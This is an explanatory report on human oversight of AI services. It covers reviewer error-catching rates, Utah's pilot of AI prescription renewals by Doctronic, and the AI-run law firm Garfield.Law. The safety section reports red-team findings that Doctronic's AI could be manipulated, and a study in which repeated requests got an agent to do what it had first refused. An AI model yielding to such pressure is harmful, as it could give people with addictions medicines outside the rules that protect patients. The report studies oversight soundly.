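| What people review, out of 1,000 answers | Errors caught | Wrong answers sent | Hours of reading | Hours per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 30 | 0 | – |
| All answers, catching 60% | 18 | 12 | 67 | 3.7 |
| All answers, catching one-third | 10 | 20 | 67 | 6.7 |
| 200 random answers, catching 60% | 3.6 | 26.4 | 13 | 3.7 |
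| The riskiest 200, catching 60% | 10.8 | 19.2 | 13 | 1.2 |
| The riskiest 200 at ten minutes each, catching 90% | 16.2 | 13.8 | 33 | 2.1 |

The row for random answers shows that reading fewer answers doesn't reduce the work per error caught unless the answers are well chosen. Choosing well can be easier with one service than with another that is equally accurate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2 percent of the first system's work and 29.6 percent of the second's, presumably because the second's doubtful cases were easier to pick out. At four minutes per review, the difference is more than six hours per 1,000 answers.

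"Risky" can mean likely to be wrong or likely to do serious harm, but the formula accounts only for the first. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends closer oversight above a certain value or where vulnerable people are involved. A fixed rule about children's health, like the one that could have caught the nursery's email, triggers that oversight even when the agent signals no uncertainty.

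In the example, checking only the selected answers leaves 12 errors unseen in the other 800. If staff later read a sample of 100 of those answers, they should expect to find one or two errors and could easily find none. A small sample will therefore not quickly reveal that the operator has misjudged which answers are risky.

### Green's case against required oversight

Governments often require a person to oversee an algorithm without asking how many of its errors that person catches. Green (2022) surveyed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and found two flaws, one of which is that people generally cannot do what the policies expect of them. One practical reason, according to Green, is that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

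The second flaw follows from the first, because a rule requiring oversight makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable even if the oversight does not work. An agency that would not issue 30 wrong decisions in every 1,000 may adopt the system because a person will check them. If that person catches a third, 20 wrong decisions still go out, the public believes the system is safe, and the agency can blame the reviewer. The junior employee at the charity was in the reviewer's position, which Elish calls the moral crumple zone. Green would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, then put both to public review before adoption.

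Oversight sometimes works, and better design can make it work more often. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) accepts that there is little evidence for reliable cooperation between people and AI, but points to cases in which operators caught a system's errors. It holds that an overseer needs enough power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. The charity's junior employee could stop an email but could not open the laboratory files, so she lacked access to the relevant information.

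A randomised trial supports the reply. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. Three of the recommendations contained serious deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, next to each case, a traffic-light rating derived from three models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The true effect could plausibly lie between 1.4 and 13.9 points, so the warnings may have helped a great deal or hardly at all. The ratings are also a more promising use of a second AI than Seymour Cash, because they came from other models and left the decision to a person.

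*Trusting the Tool* notes that people rely less on a machine if they must decide for themselves before they see its answer, but a reviewer who works out every reply before seeing the AI's draft saves little time over writing it. Explanations help when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone. Otherwise they can increase trust in wrong answers. For a mailbox, a link to the exact line in the source is therefore better than a paragraph in which the agent defends its conclusion.

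A check can also fail because of the reviewer's job itself. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes how people overseeing very accurate systems may feel useless and start to approve everything. On this view, dull or powerless work is a flaw in the safeguard that a better screen may not be enough to fix. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which came out of a seminar on human oversight, treats oversight as one layer of protection that cannot deal with every risk.

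Green's demand for evidence and his critics' interest in design are compatible, since a better design is worth requiring only if somebody has measured its effect. An operator can measure it with the method that Biro and colleagues used. It can plant faulty drafts, modelled on the service's real errors, in the reviewer's queue and hold back any that the reviewer approves. If the charity planted 20 drafts and its reviewer stopped six, it would know that *c* was roughly 30 percent, and would find it hard to justify reassuring the public that a person checks every answer. The same test would suit the physician review in Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals.

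## AI prescription renewals in Utah

Doctronic, a telehealth company, runs an AI system that decides whether to renew prescriptions for patients in Utah. Under an agreement the state announced in January 2026, physicians at first approve every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. Later they are to check renewals after the AI has sent them, and eventually only a sample. Doctronic has to show the state its results before physicians stop reviewing renewals in advance, whereas most operators decide for themselves when to stop reviewing answers before they are sent.

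### How a patient gets a renewal

When a prescription in the United States has no refills left, a licensed prescriber normally has to renew it. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, Mello, who teaches health law at Stanford, thinks the pilot deserves careful analysis because many prescriptions for chronic conditions change little over time and prescribers are not paid for renewals that patients request by email. Doctronic charges $4 per renewal, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

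The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all the parties signed despite the word "Draft" in its title, sets out the renewal procedure. The patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system searches Surescripts, a national prescription network, and passes the case to a physician if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. The system then asks the patient whether the medicine works, what side effects she has noticed, what else she takes, and whether she has allergies, new illnesses or recent laboratory results. If her answers fit clinical guidelines, the AI approves the renewal; otherwise it escalates the case to a physician. The patient can ask for a physician at any point, and so can the pharmacist, who sees that the renewal came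 from an AI.

The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if the medicine is on a list of about 190. It may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew controlled substances, which the law restricts because people may abuse them. Doctronic also left out injectable drugs. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by telehealth. The list runs from vitamins and eye drops to antidepressants and blood thinners, so a wrong renewal may be harmless or may contribute to serious bleeding.

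### The rules that Utah waived

The agreement is a *regulatory sandbox*, in which a government suspends certain rules for a limited time so that a company can test a product under supervision. Utah's legislature gave the state's AI office this power in 2024. Two other companies, ElizaChat and Dentacor, have also made such agreements in Utah, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process as States Test AI Governance*. Texas, Arizona and Delaware have sandboxes too, the law firm Hooper Lundy reports, and a bill that Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025 would let AI developers avoid some federal regulations for up to ten years.

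Utah's licensing division agreed not to treat renewals by Doctronic's AI as unlicensed practice. It also relaxed some telehealth rules for Doctronic, including a provider's duty to keep medical records and make them available to the patient.

Under a third waiver, the division will not discipline a physician who lets her name appear on a renewal, relies on the AI and never deals with the patient. The doctor who signs a prescription is ordinarily responsible for it, so without the waiver this physician would be in Elish's moral crumple zone, blamed for decisions she had not made. The waiver covers only discipline by the division, so a patient could still try to sue her.

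A state can waive only its own rules. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), federal law does not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. The pilot therefore also depends on the agency keeping that position, which could change.

The agreement also makes Doctronic "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the service. Doctronic must indemnify the AI office and the licensing division, which means it pays if a claim over a renewal costs either of them money. Although the state gave up some of its own power to punish Doctronic, the agreement does not take away any legal remedy from patients or anyone else the AI harms.

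### What patients learn and what the state receives

Before the AI asks about a prescription, Doctronic must give the patient its name and contact details, tell her that she is dealing with generative AI, explain how it will use and share her data, and tell her how to complain to the state. She must acknowledge all this before continuing. Cursor's customers, by contrast, did not know that Sam was an AI or where else to seek help.

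Each month Doctronic reports how many renewals the AI accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed. The reports also include complaints, observations from Doctronic's physicians, and a random selection of cases with names removed. Doctronic must also report any harm to a patient that it learns of. Few operators of AI services that answer outside requests collect such figures, let alone give them to a regulator. But Doctronic compiles the reports itself, and it will not hear of every patient whose health gets worse after a renewal.

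### Three phases of review

Doctronic's proposal, Schedule B of the agreement, reduces physician review in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician checks every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians check every renewal afterwards. In the third phase, they check 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month, analyse the escalated cases every quarter and review the whole system once a year.

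The second phase is the most useful idea in the scheme for other operators. Patients get their medicine as fast as they would from an unattended service, and the company still learns about nearly every disagreement. But a physician who finds a mistake has to reach the patient before she takes the pills, or at least before she takes many of them. Renewals suit this arrangement better than most answers do, because the patient has usually taken the medicine for months and a call a day later can often still prevent harm. If the water-filter charity told a nursery school to buy the F20, a check the next day would help only if the manager had not yet ordered it.

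News reports describe the phases differently. Becker's Hospital Review wrote that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. With at least nine classes on the list, that would mean at least 2,250 reviews. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only 10 percent of cases in the second phase. The state's April 2026 description fits Schedule B better, although the director of the AI office can amend the schedule in writing.

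Schedule B also sets no minimum for how often physicians must agree with the AI before the next phase begins, although it includes a plan for Doctronic to measure how often they do.

### Legion Health's pass marks

Utah's later agreement with Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medicines, does set such figures. According to a comparison by the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians' rate of agreement with the AI must exceed 98 percent for the first 250 requests, which they review before prescriptions are sent, and 99 percent for the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. Review then continues with random monthly samples.

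Legion's AI also has a narrower task. It renews maintenance medicines such as common antidepressants, but not antipsychotics, benzodiazepines or other controlled substances. It must hand the patient to a clinician at once if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. The state can learn more about each medicine from 250 requests for a few similar ones than from 250 patients spread over the 190 on Doctronic's list. Doctronic's first phase averages little more than one patient per medicine.

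Over 98 percent of 250 requests means at most four disagreements, since five would make exactly 98 percent. To see what such a result proves, suppose first that physicians disagree with none of the 250. If the true rate of disagreement is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is

(1 − *p*)^250.

This chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 1.2 percent, and it is smaller for any higher *p*. Statisticians call 1.2 percent the one-sided 95 percent upper bound. A perfect score in the first phase is therefore compatible with about 12 disagreements in every 1,000 later renewals. With four disagreements, the most allowed for a pass, the bound rises to about 3.6 percent, or 36 in 1,000.

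A mediocre system can also pass by luck. If physicians would disagree with 3 percent of its decisions in the long run, it has about one chance in eight of passing the first test. The second test is much harder to pass by luck, because it allows at most nine disagreements in 1,000 requests, which puts the bound at about 1.6 percent. A system with a 3 percent rate would fail on its tenth disagreement, after about 330 requests on average, but by then most of the patients who made those requests would probably have collected their medicine.

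These calculations assume that the later patients resemble the earlier ones. In its *Policy Memorandum* of May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges that nobody knows how the patients who choose the service differ from others. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come back almost immediately to renew a second or third medicine. Several requests from one patient are weaker evidence than the same number from different patients, because one gap in that patient's medical history can affect every request.

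### The first five months, scaled to 1,000 requests

The state published Doctronic's first results in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. The AI escalated the other 28 percent, and physicians thought 31 percent of those escalations were overcautious, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. For 1,000 requests, those rates would give the following numbers.

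| AI's decision | Physician's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Wanted more information first | 65 |
| Escalate | Agreed | 193 |
| Escalate | Found the escalation overcautious | 87 |

The physicians would thus agree with 848 of the 1,000 decisions, or 85 percent. That rate is not very helpful because it combines two kinds of disagreement. The 87 overcautious escalations take up physicians' time and make patients wait. The 65 disputed renewals are the ones that could harm someone, and in the third phase nearly all of them would go to the pharmacy unread. A physician who reads 5 to 10 percent of the 720 renewals would see between three and seven of the 65.

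In return, physicians would handle only the 280 escalated cases and a sample of 36 to 72 renewals, about a third of the work of reading all 1,000 requests. Their work would shrink further if the AI escalated fewer cases. Doctronic's other co-founder, the physician Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, but the AI office wrote that it was not "rushing to see that happen".

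Tuning would also weaken the evidence, because the 91 percent rate applies only to the version physicians reviewed. A version that approves more of the doubtful cases would probably have a lower rate. If Doctronic tunes the AI after the first phase, physicians should review another set of renewals before they are sent. Schedule B provides for regular updates to the AI's guidelines and safety limits but does not require this additional review.

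### Second opinions on the disputed renewals

Doctronic had a second physician review the renewals the first had objected to. For 97 percent of the recommended renewals, at least one physician thought the renewal was appropriate. Of the 65 disputed renewals in the example, the second physician would agree with the AI on about 43, and both physicians would want more information on about 22.

The 97 percent agreement rate is biased upward because only the objections got a second opinion, which could raise the rate but never lower it. A second physician would probably have objected to some of the 655 undisputed renewals too. Still, the second opinions show that an objection by one physician often doesn't mean the AI made a clear mistake. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that the reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other.

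If that is right, it also casts doubt on Legion's pass marks. Doctronic's rates of 91 and even 97 percent would fall short of a 98 percent target. But if careful physicians agree with each other only about nine times in ten, a careful physician doing the AI's job would fail too. A system might then pass mainly because its reviewers had stopped looking closely. Requests for common antidepressants may leave less room for disagreement, so Legion's target could be realistic for its own patients. A state that sets such a target should still first measure how often physicians agree with each other.

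### How much the agreement rates prove

The reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic, which gains from a high agreement rate. They were not necessarily dishonest, and they did object to one recommendation in eleven, but they knew what their employer hoped to find. They were also checking a system that is usually right, and reviewers like those tested by Biro and colleagues miss most errors in that situation.

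The sample was also small. If each of the first 250 patients had made one request, the AI would have recommended about 180 renewals and physicians would have disputed about 16. The true rate of disputed renewals could then be as high as 13 percent. Before the launch, Doctronic cited a study in which its treatment plans matched those of clinicians in 99.2 percent of 500 urgent-care cases. Urgent care involves different decisions from renewals, and Pavelle and Oskowitz helped write the study.

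The physicians also judged each renewal on the information the AI had collected, a weakness that would remain even with independent physicians and thousands of cases. If a patient did not mention that her kidneys were failing, and the AI did not find out, the physician would approve the renewal and the report would count it as agreement. The charity's junior employee had the same problem when she saw the draft about the F20 without the laboratory files.

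The AI office discussed this weakness in its May memorandum. A Surescripts record shows which medicines a patient has collected, while a full health record can also show a new diagnosis, a laboratory result or a doctor's decision to stop the drug. But many human prescribers also work without the full record. Covering doctors often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, and Utah's pharmacists may give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the amount last dispensed, without asking the prescriber. The office admits that this comparison is incomplete, because the patient's history matters most in chronic illness.

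The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to let it obtain their health records or to attend a free telehealth appointment, and ask those who refuse for their reasons. It could have required one of these steps for every patient, but it argued that around a fifth of adults in Utah have no primary-care doctor and that a strict rule might exclude the people the service could help most. It also argued that the list already leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory tests.

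The second argument is hard to reconcile with the rest of the memorandum. A few pages later, the office asks for current laboratory results before the AI renews certain blood thinners on the list, and for a blood test within 30 days of the first renewal of chlorthalidone, a diuretic also on the list. The office also wanted Doctronic to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list. According to the slides for the medical board, one drug has since been removed, presumably flecainide.

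### Safety reports and the red team

After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had assessed the cases in which its physicians and the AI disagreed, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk". These results are reassuring about common mistakes but provide little evidence about rare ones. They provide no evidence of how the AI would perform without physicians, because physicians had approved every prescription.

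An outside *red team*, a group that tries to make a system misbehave, also tested the AI and found potential weaknesses when users set out to manipulate it. The office concluded that safeguards limit the danger for typical users and that fixed blocks prevent the AI from supplying controlled substances. The fixed blocks are the stronger protection because a list that ordinary software enforces does not depend on how persuasive the user is. Shapira and colleagues found that repeated requests could get an agent to do what it had first refused. The concern also extends beyond typical users. When the pilot began, Becker's Hospital Review listed several safety concerns, including that people with addictions might manipulate such systems to obtain medicines.

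### The medical board's demand for suspension

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by eleven of its fourteen members. The board objected that it had learned of the agreement only after the service had started. It also argued that a renewal is a medical decision, in which a prescriber checks for side effects and new drug interactions, adjusts the dose, and asks whether the treatment still works. Patients who keep renewing without this assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

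The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) says that practising medical specialists had reviewed the pilot before launch and that the state could cancel it at any time. It mainly argues that a physician still approved every renewal, so the service already met the usual standard of care. The state invited the board to examine the data and help judge future proposals, and has since set up a working group with the board.

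That reply is a good reason not to stop the first phase, though there are doubts about how well physicians review the renewals. It does not justify the later phases, because physicians will no longer approve renewals in advance. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objected in May to this change from continuous to occasional human review. The American College of Physicians urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows that they are safe.

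Supporters can answer that delay also harms patients. Patients who run out of medicine often stop taking it, and the AI office cites an estimate of 125,000 deaths a year in the United States from patients not taking medicines as prescribed. Pavelle attributes about 30 percent of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription, including being unable to afford it. A renewal service can remove only some of these difficulties, and the office had no robust evidence of benefits after three months. Easy renewals may also have a less obvious drawback, since they remove a reason for a visit. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* notes that physicians use an expiring prescription as an occasion to see the patient and check on other problems.

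### Disclaimers and malpractice insurance

Mello's most serious criticism concerns compensation. The agreement with the state preserves patients' remedies, but Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for the system. The two documents are consistent because the state promised only that its own agreement would not take away any remedies. This did not stop Doctronic from asking patients to give up remedies when they signed up.

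In its May memorandum, the AI office examined the terms, which stated that Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and had no doctor–patient relationship with patients. They also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, six months of fees would exceed $200 only if a patient had more than 50 renewals. The office wanted the malpractice clause deleted and the other two provisions lifted for the pilot's renewals. It reasoned that Doctronic was in effect exercising the judgement for which doctors can be sued.

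Doctronic also has malpractice insurance that, according to Becker's Hospital Review, holds the AI to the same standard as a physician. That does not settle Mello's objection, because liability insurance normally pays only what the insured company owes. If a court enforced the disclaimer, Doctronic would owe the patient little, and so would the insurer. The policy would help a patient if the court did not enforce the disclaimer, particularly if her damages were more than a young company could afford. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Mello says courts have not yet decided whether a company like Doctronic bears a doctor's responsibility, mostly because no one has brought the question to court.

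The slides for the medical board list changes to the terms that "clarify liability" among the improvements to the pilot. If Doctronic adopted all of the office's proposals, a patient who sued would face roughly the same legal questions as one suing a telehealth doctor, but she would also have to show what careful work by an AI looks like. Her position would be much stronger than Liang's in Hangzhou, because she would have asked about her own treatment and the service would have acted on its answer by sending a prescription.

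### The independent review and the October pilots

When Mello published her article in March 2026, Utah had no plans for an independent evaluation. The state has since begun one to check the data Doctronic reports. The findings do not appear to be public, so the published agreement rates still depend on the judgement of the company's own physicians.

There is also no sign that physicians have stopped approving renewals in advance. They still were in August, when Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that there were "doctors in the loop" but that the AI was doing all the work. *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Origo, gave the same account in October but may have relied on older information. The first phase covers only 250 patients, so either few people have used the service or the state has held it back.

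On October 5, 2026, Utah announced three more medical pilots, one of which, run by August AI, also renews prescriptions. It covers about 148 medicines, starting with those that carry less risk, according to FOX 13 News' *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. August AI's agreement has clearer liability terms, better access to health records and outside evaluation, which are largely what critics had found missing from Doctronic's. In this respect the sandbox has worked as intended, since the state used what it learned from one company to set better terms for the next.

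The other two pilots go beyond renewals. An AI from Expect Fitness will draft physical therapy plans for women with pelvic-floor problems, and one from Nolla Health will support acne treatment. Unlike Doctronic's AI, Nolla's may write a patient's first prescription, but only for certain creams and other external medicines. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that physicians or therapists check the decisions at the start of all three pilots. Utah also signed agreements with its two largest health systems that make further pilots easier, and its slides mention about 40 new proposals.

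Mello had warned of "scope creep", in which people accept one limited use of AI and soon get a much larger one. The state opened these pilots before Doctronic's pilot had finished its first phase and before the independent review's findings were out. Starting that early is easier to defend for acne creams than it would be for heart medicines. But evidence from Doctronic's renewals cannot show that an AI can diagnose skin conditions well from photographs, so each new use needs its own test.

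### The end of the twelve months

The agreement ran for twelve months from the last signature, on October 24, 2025, so it ended around October 24, 2026, unless the state extended it. The service started only in December or January, so as much as a quarter of the term had passed before the pilot was public. Doctronic could ask for one extension of up to twelve months. It had to ask at least 30 days before the term ended, and the state had to decide before the term ran out. Neither Doctronic nor the state appears to have announced an extension.

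With an extension, the second and third phases would have to take place before October 2027 at the latest, or wait for a change in the law. Without one, the waivers have lapsed, and the licensing division can again act against an AI that authorises renewals by itself. Doctronic's physicians could presumably still renew prescriptions through ordinary telehealth visits, which cost $39. Patients who received a 90-day renewal in the last days of the term would run out of medicine in late January and need another way to renew it.

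In either case, Doctronic must give the state a written report within 30 days of the agreement's end. The report must cover any patient harm, complaints and lawsuits that resulted from the pilot.

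## A law firm in England that runs on AI

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, licensed an AI-based law firm under its ordinary rules, whereas Utah suspended some of its rules so that Doctronic's AI could renew prescriptions. *SRA approves first AI-driven law firm*, a May 2025 news release, announced the approval of Garfield.Law, which helps businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court. The firm's software may not propose case law and takes each step only with the client's approval. Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces "and for anything that goes wrong".

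Philip Young, a commercial litigator for 25 years, founded the firm with Daniel Long, a quantum physicist. Young's brother-in-law is a plumber whose customers sometimes did not pay, and the debts were too small to justify a lawyer's fees. A solicitor typically charges £50 to £250 for a letter demanding payment, according to The Lawyer Portal (2026). Garfield charges £7.50, or £2 for a polite reminder.

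### From an invoice to a court form

Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance HR consultant, used Garfield to claim £7,000 in unpaid fees from a client. A user starts a claim like hers by uploading the invoice and any contract. The software extracts the details and checks that the debt is at most £10,000, that it is not too old to sue over (the limit is usually six years), and that the contract does not send disputes to arbitration. It also checks the companies register to see whether the debtor is solvent.

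The user then chooses between a reminder and a letter before action, the formal demand that comes before a lawsuit. Garfield shows the user the facts it has gathered, drafts the letter and sends it once the user approves. The debtor learns from the letter that Garfield is an AI service, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*.

If the debtor does not pay, Garfield drafts the claim form and the particulars of claim, which set out what the debtor owes and why. The user approves and pays for these too, and Garfield sends them to the court electronically. For a claim of Taquidir's size, the court charges a further £455. If the debtor ignores the claim, Garfield applies for a default judgment, which a claimant can win when the debtor has not responded. Young estimates that debtors defend only 2 to 5 percent of claims.

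Taquidir's client defended the claim and made a counterclaim. Garfield prepared the response, four witness statements and the bundle of documents for the trial, according to Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*. A human barrister argued the case at Wandsworth County Court on May 14, 2026 (Solicitor News' *SRA-regulated AI law firm wins first court case*). The judge awarded Taquidir the full sum and dismissed the counterclaim. Taquidir paid Garfield about £400 plus expenses. The judgment is unreported, so most of these details come from Garfield.

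### What the client and the solicitor can each check

The client checks the facts and the solicitor checks the law and procedure. This division is sensible because a freelancer knows what work she did and what she charged. But the client's check can be very quick. On Garfield AI's own podcast, Young describes a user who recovered about £7,000 after spending four minutes on the platform, including uploading the invoice and approving the letter.

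The debtor is a third party, and neither the client nor the solicitor who reviews the work represents him. The client has little reason to correct a mistake that makes the debt larger, and a solicitor who sees only the client's documents may not notice it. Taquidir's case depended on whether an oral agreement existed and what its terms were. A solicitor could check whether her witness statement was clear, but only the trial could test whether it was true. Human law firms have the same difficulty catching such mistakes.

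The ban on case law addresses a well-known problem, that language models sometimes invent court decisions, but it does not cover every legal error. Owens (2026) reports in *A British AI law firm just won a court case* that the law firm Pinsent Masons submitted AI-drafted letters that twice misquoted insolvency legislation. Garfield's main protection against such errors is a set of fixed rules, based on Young's experience, that limits what the language model can do. In the American Arbitration Association's August 2025 podcast *Garfield Law*, Long explains that ordinary code, not the model, determines whether a claim meets the legal conditions. The team also has the software play users with and without valid claims to find where it goes wrong.

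Young says the firm can track the quality of its results mathematically, but it does not appear to have published an error rate. It reports that clients started more than 600 claims in a little over a year and that it recovered or resolved more than £500,000, or about £800 per claim. These figures show that many debtors pay, but not that the demands were correct, since a debtor may pay a slightly wrong bill to avoid going to court.

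### The plan to check only a sample

At launch, Young read everything the system produced. He never meant to keep doing this, and in The Geek in Review's *Philip Young of Garfield AI* (2025) he called it unrealistic in the long term. Most small-claims documents follow templates or vary little, so he expects to be able to measure their accuracy once he has enough of them. He would then check samples and concentrate on the riskiest cases, which he thinks are the defended ones.

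Young does not seem to have made this change. After a court ruling in September 2025 on who may conduct litigation, he wrote that a qualified solicitor "checks each document before it is sent", according to Legal Futures' *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur*. No later announcement of sampling appears to be public. Owens writes that Garfield prepared Taquidir's documents "without any human lawyer involvement", which contradicts Young unless it refers only to drafting. Owens's article also dates the trial to June 22, the day the article was published, so it is weak evidence that the checks have stopped.

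Garfield is therefore not yet an unattended service. One person can probably still read everything it produces. If each of the 600 claims produced five documents and Young spent ten minutes on each document, he would have needed 500 hours, or about nine hours a week. With ten times as many claims, he would need ninety hours a week. The Law Society Gazette also thought personal checks would not be viable if the system became widely used. The firm may move towards sampling sooner than that because its prices are low. A £2 reminder that takes four minutes to check brings in only £30 for an hour of a solicitor's time.

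In defended cases, the other side has a reason to look for mistakes and a judge hears the dispute. When a debtor ignores a claim, nobody on the other side checks the amount, and an error can end up in a default judgment. Young's sample should therefore include plenty of unanswered claims rather than concentrate on defended cases. He has not announced how accurate the documents must be before he stops reading every one, whereas Utah set pass marks for Legion Health's prescription renewals.

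### A named solicitor and compulsory insurance

The Solicitors Regulation Authority's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)* shows that Garfield received its licence on March 14, 2025, and names Young as head of legal practice and head of finance. He is also the firm's compliance officer, who answers to the regulator for whether the service follows professional rules. In August 2025, he reported that he was meeting the regulator every quarter. So anyone who receives a bad letter from Garfield can find out who must explain it, which was harder for the people who received AI Village's emails.

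Young accepted in advance that he would answer for what Garfield's system writes, whether or not he foresaw a particular sentence. This closes Matthias's responsibility gap as far as accountability is concerned, although people may still disagree about how much blame he deserves. He is also not in Elish's moral crumple zone, because he designed much of the system and can change it or switch it off. A junior solicitor hired to put her name to the firm's letters could easily be in that position.

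Giving one person so many roles also creates a risk. Young checks the documents and oversees the firm's compliance, but as chief executive he also has an interest in its growth. Legal Futures reported that the team of about 15 included four solicitors and a barrister, so someone else could check whether his reviews catch errors.

A client of Garfield also has protections that an unlicensed advice service need not offer. For example, according to Zoppi & Co's *Terms of service*, the business is unregulated, its clients cannot claim on the regulator's Compensation Fund, and it need not carry insurance on the regulator's minimum terms. The fund can pay people who are owed money by a regulated firm because of dishonesty, missing insurance or a failure to account for funds. An unregulated business like this also cannot issue court proceedings for its clients.

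Some businesses fall between the two. According to its terms, Salient Law's solicitors are individually regulated and clients may be able to complain to the Legal Ombudsman about work they supervise, but the business need not hold equivalent insurance. A client therefore cannot tell from a solicitor's name alone how much money would be available to pay a claim over the advice.

If Garfield missed a deadline and its client lost a good claim, the client could seek compensation from the firm, which must be insured, but would normally have to prove carelessness and a loss. The insurance does less for a debtor, who is not Garfield's client. In the small claims court the loser does not generally pay the winner's legal costs, so a debtor who hires a lawyer and defeats a mistaken claim may still have to pay the lawyer's fees.

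### Answering for letters that nobody read

A sceptic could argue that a named solicitor is a formality once the firm sends thousands of letters. The solicitor cannot read them all and would miss many errors if he tried, as reviewers tend to when most drafts are correct. The client would have someone to complain to, but the letter would be no better. AI errors at other law firms partly support this objection. Pinsent Masons had plenty of accountable solicitors and still misled the High Court with AI search results. Accountability led the firm to refer itself to the regulator afterwards, but did not prevent the error.

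Defenders of the arrangement can reply that law firms have always worked this way. A partner answers for letters that trainees and clerks write, though she reads only some of them. People still regard her responsibility as real because she chooses the staff, trains them and decides what they may do alone. Young has similar control over the software, and a better record of what it did than most partners have of their clerks' work.

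Garfield is only partly comparable to a clerk. A clerk may notice that an invoice looks odd and ask about it, while software detects only what its makers prepared it for or what the model happens to pick up. If Garfield calculated interest wrongly, the error could also be in every letter of that kind, whereas two clerks would seldom make the same mistake. Sampling would probably reveal such an error, but the firm has to rely on the client to catch a single misread invoice.

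The reply therefore justifies a solicitor in checking only a sample of routine letters, provided he measures the errors and acts on them, but not in lending the firm his name and checking nothing.

### Mazur and the conduct of litigation

Meanwhile, English courts were deciding how much a solicitor may delegate to other people. Conducting litigation is a reserved activity, so doing it without authorisation is a crime. The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys had sued Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart over unpaid fees, a debt claim much like those Garfield handles. Its solicitors issued the claim online, and the man who signed the particulars held no practising certificate, according to Taylor Wessing's *Who can do what in litigation* (2026). Mazur and Stuart objected that he was conducting litigation unlawfully.

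On September 16, 2025, the High Court held that unauthorised staff may not conduct litigation even under a solicitor's supervision. Foot Anstey's *The Mazur judgment* describes the alarm among law firms that their everyday delegation might be criminal. Young argued that the ruling posed no problem for Garfield, because software is not a "person" under the Legal Services Act and so cannot conduct litigation, and because a solicitor checked every document anyway. The firm presented the ruling as a reason for others to adopt AI (Legal IT Insider's *Garfield Law shares “£7k in 5 minutes” debt recovery*).

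Young's second argument was stronger. If the software cannot conduct litigation, somebody else must be doing it, and the obvious candidate is a solicitor who has read and approved the claim form. That answer becomes less convincing once nobody at the firm reads the form before it goes to court.

The Court of Appeal reversed the High Court on March 31, 2026. It held that unauthorised staff may carry out litigation tasks on behalf of an authorised person who keeps responsibility for those tasks, and who is then treated in law as conducting the litigation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court of Appeal confirms unauthorised individuals can lawfully perform tasks* adds that such delegation requires proper direction, management, supervision and control. The supervision required depends on the circumstances, and the court left the details to the regulators.

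The appeal concerned human staff. One of the three judges, Sir Colin Birss, had praised Garfield's technology in 2024. If courts apply the same reasoning to software, Young could lawfully move to checking only a sample of the work, but he would need to show that he really controlled it. Bristol Law Society's *Mazur* warns that supervision must be "real, proportionate, and evidenced" and that inadequate supervision can still lead to criminal liability. For Garfield, good evidence would include records of the documents a solicitor read, the errors he found and the changes the firm made as a result.

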